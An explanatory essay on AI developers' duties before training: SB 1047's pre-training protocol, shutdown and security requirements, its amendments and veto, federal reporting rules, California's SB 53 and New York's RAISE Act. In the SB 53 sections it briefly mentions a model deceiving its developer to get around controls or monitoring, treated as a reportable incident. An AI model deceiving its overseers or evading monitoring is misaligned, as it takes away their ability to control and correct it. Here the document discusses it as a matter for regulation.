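# Obligations before training in frontier safety frameworks and AI legislation

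## What is an obligation before training, and why does its timing matter?

An obligation before training is a duty an AI developer has before starting the computation that produces a model. No model exists to test yet, so the duty has to concern something else, such as a document, a message to an authority, the security of a data centre, a prediction or a permit. Such duties appear in bills and statutes on advanced AI and in frontier safety frameworks, which are AI companies' written policies on which severe risks they will test for and which safeguards they will apply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey for policymakers that more than 100 independent experts helped to write, counts twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most of this practice was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

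The more familiar kind of rule applies when a company puts a product on the market. The case for applying rules earlier depends on how developers make these models and what they can still change once they have started.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts step by step. Months before training starts, the developer decides how large the model will be, how much data it will learn from, and how many chips training will use and for how long. These choices largely determine the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so once both are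 fixed, the developer can estimate compute before training. The EU AI Act's *Recital 112* relies on this: training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources".

Planning also involves many experiments. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how one team trained SmolLM3, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Before the main run, the team had to choose an architecture, an optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), a schedule for the size of the adjustments, and a mixture of data sources. It tested possible changes in short, cheap runs, known as ablations, and its rule was to adopt only changes that testing had shown to help. At the largest companies, such work uses far more compute than the final training run. The research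 group Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024.

Meanwhile, other staff collect and clean the data, removing duplicates and sometimes filtering out harmful or dangerous material. In the next stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict this very large body of data. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is still largely unrefined.

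Post-training comes next and includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts the weights according to scores. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. RL was once a small addition to pretraining, but it is growing. In experiments on small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of compute to give to RL rose from about 20% to about 28% as the models grew from 50 million to 680 million parameters. Frontier models are far larger, so these percentages may not apply to them. If the best share for RL still rises with model size, a rule that covers only pretraining will apply to a shrinking part of the work.

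A company usually gives a finished model to its own staff first, which is called internal deployment. This stage can last for months and may never lead to a public release. Any public release is followed by monitoring and further updates. In practice the stages overlap, and a company may be testing an early version of a model while still training a later one.

### What a developer can and cannot take back

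A developer can stop a training run. In August 2026, OpenAI paused RL training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned RL run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. But a developer cannot easily change what has already gone into the weights.

Changing a model's size or architecture after training begins generally means starting over. Data choices are also hard to correct later, though less obviously. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that the selection of pretraining data greatly affects what a system can do and how it tends to behave. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compared later corrections with filtering the data beforehand and found that it is hard to remove knowledge permanently through later corrections. A developer that discovers a bad choice midway can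 accept it, patch it in post-training, or start over. Hugging Face started over after 1 trillion of its 11 trillion tokens. On a $300 million run, the same fraction would cost about $27 million.

The developer can still make many other decisions, such as which tasks to use in RL, which filters to place around the finished system, and who may use it. Security falls between the two groups because a company can strengthen its defences at any point in the run but cannot recall weights that have already been stolen.

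A second reason to look earlier than release is that harm can occur before it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed, and that the company paused access. Anthropic also treats use by its own staff as a step with its own risks. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an alignment assessment (a check for unwanted goals and behaviour) that it carried out before internal deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists internally deployed systems among the subjects with the least public information.

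This second reason, failures during internal use, supports a check before that use, when a model exists and people can test it. A duty before *training* has to be justified by something that goes wrong during the run itself, such as theft or dangerous behaviour in a training environment, or by a choice that the run makes hard to undo.

### Five kinds of duty

The simplest requirement before training is a written plan. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required each developer to have a safety and security protocol "before beginning to initially train a covered model". A plan is easy to produce, and its value depends on whether it commits the developer to anything and whether anyone outside the company reads it.

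A duty to notify usually requires a developer to tell an authority the size of a training run, for practical reasons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that developers can estimate compute before a model exists, and that those who operate or monitor the computing facilities may be able to verify it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that pretraining is the easiest stage to monitor because it tends to need the most compute. Both works warn that compute is a poor proxy for risk. The notification tells an authority that a large training run is planned, but almost nothing about what the model will be able to do.

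Securing the facilities is a more physical duty. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) lists administrative, technical and physical cybersecurity protections among the measures that SB 1047 placed before training. An inspector could examine these protections before a model exists, which makes them well suited to being a requirement before training.

A capability forecast predicts what a model will be able to do, or when it will cross some level of dangerous ability. This is much harder than forecasting compute. A developer can predict that a run will use 3×10^26 FLOP by multiplying chips by hours, but a prediction that the model will be able to help a novice make a weapon is a scientific claim, and the small experiments it might be based on can mislead. Hugging Face found that promising results from small runs sometimes failed to hold at full scale, even for ordinary performance, which is much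 easier to measure than dangerous ability.

The most demanding duty is to obtain approval. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that developers obtain a "Training Authorization" from a regulator before any run above a large compute threshold, a system modelled mainly on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft types. The authorization would specify details of the model, a timeline, estimates of capability progress, and verification of agreed safety and security measures. It therefore includes nearly all the other duties and adds a decision by someone other than the developer. Unlike a company that only has to notify an authority, one that needs approval must wait for an answer before it starts training.

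Some writers would introduce these duties in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies should first notify the government of planned frontier runs. As risks rise, regulators would also require a risk assessment before each run and eventually their own approval, much as they already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. The rocket comparison slightly overstates what a regulator could check before training, because there is not yet anything equivalent to a finished rocket to examine.

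### Start conditions and other duties

Two rules can require the same document but have very different effects on a developer's schedule. A start condition is something that must exist, or that somebody must approve, before training may begin. SB 1047's phrase "before beginning" set such a condition, so a developer would have broken the law by starting training without the required protocol.

A lifecycle duty applies throughout a model's development and use, but does not require anything to be done before development starts. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, the company's risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", during development and after deployment. This wording does not require the company to delay a training run. Lifecycle duties can still be demanding, and a legal one may apply from the first day of the lifecycle, so it matters a great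 deal when the lifecycle begins. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start the lifecycle at the large pretraining run, which excludes planning and smaller experimental runs.

A duty before release comes later still. It typically requires tests on the finished model, which have the major advantage of producing evidence about the model itself. But a developer can fully meet this duty even if it trained the model in a poorly secured building, on data it should have removed.

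### An example run

Suppose a developer fixes its plan for a training run on 1 January 2027. The run will start on 1 March, last 180 days, use 3×10^26 FLOP and cost $300 million. If the developer uses compute and spends money at a constant rate throughout the run, the calendar looks like this.

| Date in 2027 | Day of the run | Compute used so far | Money spent so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January (plan fixed) | – | 0 | 0 |
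| 1 March (training starts) | 1 | 0 at the start of the day | 0 at the start of the day |
| 6 March | 6 | 10^25 FLOP | $10 million |
| 29 April | 60 | 10^26 FLOP | $100 million |
| 27 August (training ends) | 180 | 3×10^26 FLOP | $300 million |

The figures in this example are invented but realistic. As of July 2026, the largest known training run on Epoch AI's list was for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $490 million and took 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. In proportion, the example run would cost $294 million and keep about 34,000 of these chips busy day and night for six months. That length is also realistic, since Epoch AI calculates that runs make little economic sense only beyond about nine months, when a developer would do better to wait for improved hardware and methods.

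The two intermediate rows show compute thresholds that laws use. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP, and American legislation has favoured 10^26. If a duty applies only once the running total passes 10^26, it reaches this developer at the end of April, when a third of the compute has been used and the data and architecture are long settled. A duty triggered at 10^25 still arrives nearly a week after training starts. Neither duty can work as a condition for starting training, whatever the drafters intended.

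The remedy is to tie the duty to the plan, because on 1 January the developer already knows that the run will pass both thresholds. That leaves 59 days to write, notify, secure or apply. But a developer might plan a run of 9×10^25 FLOP in good faith, like the result, and then add enough reinforcement learning to exceed 10^26. A duty with a threshold of 10^26 would not have applied to the original plan, and pretraining would be over by the time the plan changed.

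Rules differ in when they apply, what must exist by then, and what happens if it doesn't. A rule may apply when the developer plans the run, when it first updates the weights, when a threshold is passed, or at a later event such as internal use. The "safety plan" it requires may be a published document with named tests and limits, or a file that no outsider ever sees. As the example shows, two rules with identical wording can have very different effects depending on how they are enforced. If a court can forbid the run in February, the developer loses time and whatever its idle chips cost. If the only sanction is a fine that arrives in the autumn, the model exists by then, and the developer may have treated the fine as another cost of training it. If the duty is a company's own promise, the company may face no sanction beyond the embarrassment of breaking it.

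## What would California's SB 1047 have required before training?

SB 1047's earliest duties would have applied just before the first weight update. Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the bill in February 2024. Both houses of the California legislature passed it in late August, by 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate, according to two press releases from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, so no company had to comply. The version that reached the governor, called the enrolled text, is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

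### Covered models and critical harms

The bill applied to developers of a "covered model". Until the end of 2026, this meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million. The developer would estimate this cost using average market prices for cloud compute at the start of training, even if it owned its chips or prices changed during the run. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) could also create a new covered model if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From January 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could change the compute figures but not the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation.

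In June 2024, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the threshold compute, so the bill would have covered none of them. A model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs, so falling prices could also have taken large models out of the bill's scope. In *Guide to SB 1047*, a clause-by-clause reading of the August text, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was very confident that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by 2027. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 works out at about $98 million per 10^26 operations, almost exactly the bill's cost threshold. A company could not have avoided the duties by training in another state, because they applied to any developer that did business in California. Wiener (2024) made this point in *Response to Your Letter Regarding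 California Senate Bill 1047*, addressed to Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress who had criticised the bill.

The definition describes a model that has already been trained, but the first duties would have applied before training. A developer would have had to apply the definition to its own plan, using a compute forecast and a current price. This works well for a run that goes as planned, but badly for the developer in the earlier example, whose extra reinforcement learning takes a smaller run past 10^26 operations. The bill did not define "training", so it was unclear whether the extra reinforcement learning counted as part of the original training. If it did, the model would have become a covered model months after the first duties were due. If it did not, the bill would not have covered the model, because the fine-tuning rule applied only to models that were already covered.

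The duties aimed to prevent "critical harm", which the bill defined as four kinds of harm. The first was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them. The third was the same level of casualties or damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, if its conduct would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence when committed by a human. The fourth was other harm of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's own conduct had not caused or "materially enabled".

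### The eight duties in section 22603(a)

Section 22603(a) lists eight things that a developer had to do before beginning to train a covered model.

Under SB 1047's first pre-training requirement, the developer would have had to put in place reasonable administrative, technical and physical cybersecurity protections against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. These had to be appropriate to the model's risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", the bill's term for skilled attackers with significant resources. Because the model would not yet exist, the developer would have had to judge those risks from what it expected the model to be like.

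The developer would also have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training run, the model and all modified versions, so long as the developer controlled them. When carrying out a shutdown, the developer would have had to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure, for instance because a power company had come to rely on the model.

The longest item is the written safety and security protocol. It had to cover the risks of the model's whole life cycle, and to make compliance with its own terms a condition of training, operating or possessing the model, or giving outsiders access to it. The bill also specified nine kinds of content:

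- (A) protections and procedures that, if they worked, would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm;
- (B) requirements objective and detailed enough for the developer or a third party to tell whether the developer had followed them;
- (C) a procedure for testing whether the model, or modified versions of it, posed such a risk;
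- (D) an explanation of how the tests dealt with modifications after training, such as fine-tuning or access to new tools;
- (E) an explanation of how the tests dealt with the possibility that someone might use the model to make dangerous modifications or to create another dangerous covered model;
- (F) a description of how the developer would meet its obligations under the law;
- (G) a description of how it would put the required safeguards in place;
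- (H) the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown;
- (I) the procedure for changing the protocol.

Items (D) and (E) seem the hardest to write in advance, because they concern what other people might do with a model that nobody has trained yet. Under the bill, the original developer remained responsible for versions that others had fine-tuned below the thresholds. In June, the Assembly committee doubted whether a developer could guarantee a model's safety through so much further training. It cited leaked specifications suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. It also cited OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. By these figures, a dataset 65 million times smaller than the original could be enough to change the model noticeably. The later $10 million floor on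 fine-tuning exempted small modifiers from the bill's duties but did not ease this problem for the original developer.

Item (H) is more promising because it would have made the developer decide what should stop the run before spending most of the money. But item (I) allowed changes, so the developer could have loosened its shutdown conditions in the middle of a run, provided the new protocol still met the standard of reasonable care. It would have had 30 days after a material change to publish the new version.

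The other five duties are shorter, and most of them continue long after training starts. The list includes an annual review, for example, which no developer could complete before training begins. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* therefore describes the list as duties "prior to and during training". The table separates what a developer could finish before the first weight update from what it could only plan.

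| Duty under 22603(a) | Can be finished before training | Can only be planned |
|---|---|---|
| (1) Cybersecurity | Access controls and defences at the facilities | Protection of later copies and versions |
| (2) Full shutdown | A working way to stop the training run | A way to stop copies that are in use |
| (3) Safety and security protocol | The document, with all nine kinds of content | The tests and safeguards it describes |
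| (4) Implementation as written | Appointment of responsible senior staff | Their monitoring and reporting |
| (5) Retention | Filing of the first unredacted copy | Keeping it, with all revisions, until five years after the model is withdrawn |
| (6) Annual review | Nothing | Every review |
| (7) Publication | A redacted copy online and with the attorney general | Updated copies within 30 days of a material change |
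| (8) Other appropriate measures | Measures whose need is already clear | Measures whose need appears only from the model's behaviour |

Developers could make the redactions in item (7) only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and the attorney general could ask to see the full text.

Item (8) required developers to take "reasonable care" to implement other appropriate measures to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law, meaning the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The bill listed considerations to help a court decide whether a developer had met this standard, including the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol's quality compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. This gave a company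 some reason not to write an empty protocol, although the comparison would have been less demanding if the whole industry wrote poor ones.

### Testing comes before use

Section 22603(b) would have required the tests themselves before a developer used a covered model for any purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model or to legal compliance, or made it available for commercial or public use. The developer would first have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and record the tests and their results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It would also have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make sure that people could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm they caused, back to the model. Section 22603(c) would have prohibited such use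 or release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to show before training that it had a procedure for finding out whether the model was dangerous, and then run that procedure and act on the result before the model was used. The bill did not require developers to test intermediate versions at any set point during training, though a company could have included such tests in its protocol.

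Because of the phrase about purposes, section 22603(b) would also have covered internal deployment. If a company's engineers used the new model to write ordinary product code, they would be using it for something other than its own training or evaluation, so the section would apply even if the company never released the model. SB 1047 would thus have required testing before internal deployment, when new kinds of failure can appear, as OpenAI found with its long-task model.

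The example run starts in March 2027, so the compute threshold would be the figure set by the Government Operations Agency, or 10^26 operations if the agency had not set one. If the threshold is still 10^26, the bill applies to the run. By 1 March, the developer's security and shutdown systems must work, senior staff must have taken responsibility, and the developer must have published the redacted protocol online and sent it to the attorney general. It can start training without waiting for a reply. Nothing changes legally when the run passes 10^26 operations on 29 April, because the duties have applied since the start.

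Training ends on 27 August. Section 22603(b) does not apply while the company is only testing the model. If engineers want to use it for everyday coding from 15 September, the company must have the assessment, test records and safeguards ready by that date, and must send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance by 15 October. The deadline before use falls more than six months after the deadline before training, and the law does not require any testing until the company has spent the full $300 million.

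### What the February bill asked for

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it on 7 February, would have required much more before training. A developer would have had to determine at the outset whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities in the planned model. The April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) made this determination optional and called it a "limited duty exemption". The Assembly committee removed the exemption in June.

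A developer that could not rule out such capabilities had more obligations than under the final version. It had to implement all applicable guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and the Frontier Model Division, a new state office, as well as industry best practices. Its protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety and identify the specific tests and results that would be enough to show that the model was safe, in enough detail for others to repeat the testing. The developer had to submit the protocol only to the Frontier Model Division and did not have to publish it.

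The ninth duty, the most far-reaching, would have required a developer to "refrain from initiating training" if an unreasonable risk remained that someone, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. It was the only provision in any version of the bill that would have made a model's expected danger an express reason not to train it.

In the June amendments, the committee replaced that duty with the general requirement to take other reasonable measures, which became item (8). The committee also strengthened the rule on release. It argued that "refrain" might only oblige a developer to try its best, and replaced the word with a clear prohibition. It explained that change at some length, but gave no separate reason for dropping the bar on training. Part of that bar remained in item (A) of the protocol, which refers to a duty to take reasonable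 care to avoid *producing* a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A court might have found that a developer breached this duty by going ahead with a run that it had good reason to think would produce such a model. But that finding would have depended on an argument about negligence, which is much less certain than an explicit rule.

Other changes made the duties easier to apply before training. The February definition also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. By June the definition depended only on compute and cost, which developers can estimate from a training plan. Developers also no longer had to implement all the guidance from NIST and others, but only to consider it.

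The committee also narrowed the shutdown duty in response to open-source developers, who publish their weights for anyone to download and cannot then recall them. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that holding these developers responsible for uses beyond their control would impede their ability to publish models at all, and that earlier attempts to fix the definition were hard to interpret. After the June amendments, the duty covered only modified versions that the developer controlled, and the developer could build the shutdown mechanism into the hardware that trained or ran the model. The enrolled text applied the same limit to the model itself. This answered the objection, but Mowshowitz noted that nobody would be able to shut down a published model if that became necessary.

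### Anthropic's objections and the August amendments

Anthropic (2024) set out the most detailed criticism from a company that would have had to comply, in a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company agreed that frontier developers should have a protocol and publish it. Its main objection was that the bill, as it then stood, would have let the state sue a developer for large penalties because its protocol fell below the required standard, even before any harm had occurred.

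Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what the right standard was, so if state officials set the details of frontier safety frameworks by law, they might choose the wrong ones. It cited its experience with its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had published less than a year before. Senior staff, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting the policy, yet the first attempt to apply it to a product launch revealed many ambiguities. The argument is reasonable against detailed rules on testing, but weaker against the duties on security and shutdown, which do not depend on a settled science of how to test AI models.

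Anthropic proposed that the state require a protocol without prescribing its contents. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its poor protocol had contributed to it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a developer had failed to write, publish or implement a protocol, if it had made false statements about one, or if there was an imminent catastrophic risk.

In its letter, Anthropic also said it was impractical to describe every later test, completely and reproducibly, before starting a training run of several months. It asked the legislature to change wording that could be read as preventing outsiders from testing a model until someone had already tested it.

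Wiener's amendments of 15 August met many of these points. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the record of specific tests moved from before training to before deployment because testing can be iterative and it may not be possible to specify tests upfront. According to Calvin, "reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care" because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. The amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division and limited most civil penalties for developers to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They strengthened the duties before training in one respect, by requiring developers to publish their protocols. Mowshowitz reads the exception for "training or reasonable evaluation" as the answer to the testing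 trap, because it allowed a developer to evaluate its model without first meeting the duties that depended on the evaluation.

Even after the amendments, the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it, before any harm occurred. Calvin argued that Californian courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a high bar that the state could meet when it truly needed to. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that this power was much narrower than before but "still a vector for overreach", and that the new rules on audits were ambiguous. It still judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. It described the amended bill as halfway between the original and its own proposal.

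The compromise made sense for the contents of a protocol, about which people can reasonably disagree, but it is harder to defend for duties that a developer could finish before training. Whether a company has published a protocol by 1 March is a simple question of fact, and Anthropic had been willing to let the state enforce that duty before any harm occurred. Under the final text, a developer that missed the date could have faced an injunction, but not a fine unless the failure led to harm or an imminent threat.

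Some critics, including Lofgren in her letter to Wiener, objected that the necessary standards did not exist yet. Wiener replied that NIST had just issued a detailed draft on managing the misuse of such models, and that leading companies had already made similar commitments at a summit in Seoul. He wrote that waiting for standards to become completely clear would mean never legislating. Because the NIST guidance was still a draft, it probably could not have supported a stronger requirement than the bill's, which was to "consider" guidance.

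Wiener also emphasised that the bill did not require a licence or government clearance to develop or deploy a model. The sponsors' web page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* likewise said that developers assessed their own models and did not have to wait for an agency's approval. The enrolled text supports this, since section 22603(a) set a condition for starting training that a developer could meet on its own, unlike the training authorisation proposed in *Certified Safe*.

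### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's choice of models, not to any of the eight duties individually. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted". But he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wrote that any Californian approach had to rest on empirical evidence and an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

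The governor's point about size is fair, and the works on compute discussed earlier make it too. But the alternative he preferred, judging a system by its actual risks and uses, would be very difficult to apply before training. On 1 March the developer in the example knows how much compute it will use and roughly what this will cost, but not which hospitals or banks will later use the model, or for what. A law based on those uses would have to wait until the model existed and had customers, so the governor's objection to the threshold was in effect also an objection to regulating before training, although he did not present it that way.

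The complaint about strict standards is weaker. Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. In a press release from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis. He observed that the governor had faulted it both for going too far and for not going far enough, and said he would have welcomed these criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill.

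## What do the laws and bills since SB 1047 ask for before training?

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, developers in the United States already had a federal duty that could apply before training. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* had created it in October 2023. The state laws that followed the veto borrow a good deal from SB 1047, but none requires a company to report a training run that it is only planning.

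### The federal reporting duty

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, according to Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). These were broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

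The law firm Brownstein lists "ongoing or planned activities" related to training among the subjects of the reports, as well as the ownership and possession of the weights. Companies also had to describe how they protected the training process from attackers, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The order also required the Secretary of Homeland Security to send the President recommendations on "regulating or overseeing the training" of models that might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The White House was therefore at least considering controls on training, although the order only required companies to report.

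In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have notified the bureau of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and of large computing clusters, including their plans for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent follow-up questions. Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives the cluster threshold as 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at full capacity, could train a model above the 10^26 threshold in less than twelve days.

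The timing of the notice would have depended on how early the company planned the run. A run planned more than six months ahead would first have appeared in a notice three to six months before it started. The developer in the example run fixes its plan only 59 days before training. A quarter lasts about 91 days, so there is roughly a one in three chance that no reporting date would fall between the plan and the first weight update, in which case the bureau would have heard about the run after it had begun. Even a timely notice would not have delayed the run, because the company did not need a reply before starting.

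According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The department had not yet finalized the rule.

### California's SB 53

Wiener introduced a narrower bill in 2025. Newsom signed it on 29 September, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the law adopts key elements of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, from an expert group that Newsom convened after the veto.

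The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train it. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no cost threshold for the model, so cheaper computing cannot take a large model out of the law's scope.

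Because the definition uses the words "initiated" and "intends", a company that has only planned a run is not yet a frontier developer, but it becomes one at the first weight update if it intends to pass the threshold. The definition also counts reinforcement learning toward the threshold, which SB 1047 left unclear. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a company extends a smaller run past 10^26 in this way, the law covers the company from when it decides to do so.

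A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework" covering ten topics. These include:

- how it defines and assesses capability thresholds for catastrophic risk;
- how it applies safeguards in light of those assessments;
- how it reviews both when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally";
- how it protects unreleased weights from theft and unauthorised changes;
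- how it manages risks from internal use, including a model that gets around its oversight.

The law requires a company to have a framework for as long as it qualifies as a large frontier developer, and the timing does not depend on any training run. None of the ten topics concerns the decision to start training. The closest is the security of unreleased weights, because weights exist from the first update. As with the other topics, the law requires a company to describe its own practices and follow them, but sets no minimum. SB 1047 would have required reasonable protections regardless of what the company's document contained.

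The duties tied to a particular model apply at release. Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report, and a large developer's report must include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the purpose is mainly development or evaluation, so use by the company's own staff does not trigger the report. A large developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. A late change to the bill removed these internal-use assessments from public disclosure, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The legislature also dropped a requirement for annual outside audits, which would have started in 2030 in the version that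 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed.

Suppose the company in the example had revenue of $2 billion in 2026 but has never trained a model this large. SB 53 then applies to its run as follows.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | The company fixes its plan | Nothing yet |
| 1 March | Training starts | A published framework, from this day on |
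| 29 April | The run passes 10^26 operations | Nothing new |
| 27 August | Training ends | Nothing new |
| 15 September | Engineers start using the model for everyday coding | Whatever review the framework provides for; a summary of any risk assessment in the next quarterly submission |
| 1 November | Public release | The transparency report |

The better reading of the law is that this company needs its framework on the first day of training. That is in effect a condition for starting, although the legislature did not write it as one. On the strictest reading, the company has no frontier model on 1 March, because the law defines one as a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. But that reading would give the words "initiated the training" no effect, and courts usually avoid such results.

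It matters only for newcomers, however, because OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that have already trained a model above the threshold remain frontier developers and must have a framework whether or not they are about to train anything. When they start another run, their existing framework extends to the new model, whereas SB 1047 would have required a separate protocol for each covered model.

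SB 53 could still restrict training more than its ten topics suggest. A large developer must comply with its own framework, so if it writes there that it will not start a run until its data centre meets a certain security standard, that promise becomes a legal duty. The company can later remove the promise. It must publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days, but it does not have to wait before acting on the change. Because such promises are binding while they remain in the framework, companies have a reason to leave them out, and the law does not require them.

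A developer must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. This could happen during reinforcement learning, so the duty can apply in the middle of a training run. Because the report follows the incident, it gives the state information about training but doesn't control how training starts.

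### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Under that version, a company that was not yet a large developer had to put a written safety protocol in place before training a model that would make it one.

An amendment later removed this condition. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repealed the original article and replaced it with text that follows SB 53 almost word for word. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the test for a large developer is now revenue above $500 million instead of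 spending on compute. The new text dropped the rule for newcomers.

The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A training run brings a developer under the act on the same terms as in California. The framework must cover the same ten topics, but the developer must describe "in detail" how it handles them. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days. As in California, the transparency report is due at or before release.

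New York added one rule with no counterpart in SB 53. Under section 1428, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs of the regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Developing a model includes training it, so this is a condition for starting training. The statement need only list the company's names and addresses, its main owners, and three people for the office to contact. It does not have to mention any planned training run. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes hands.

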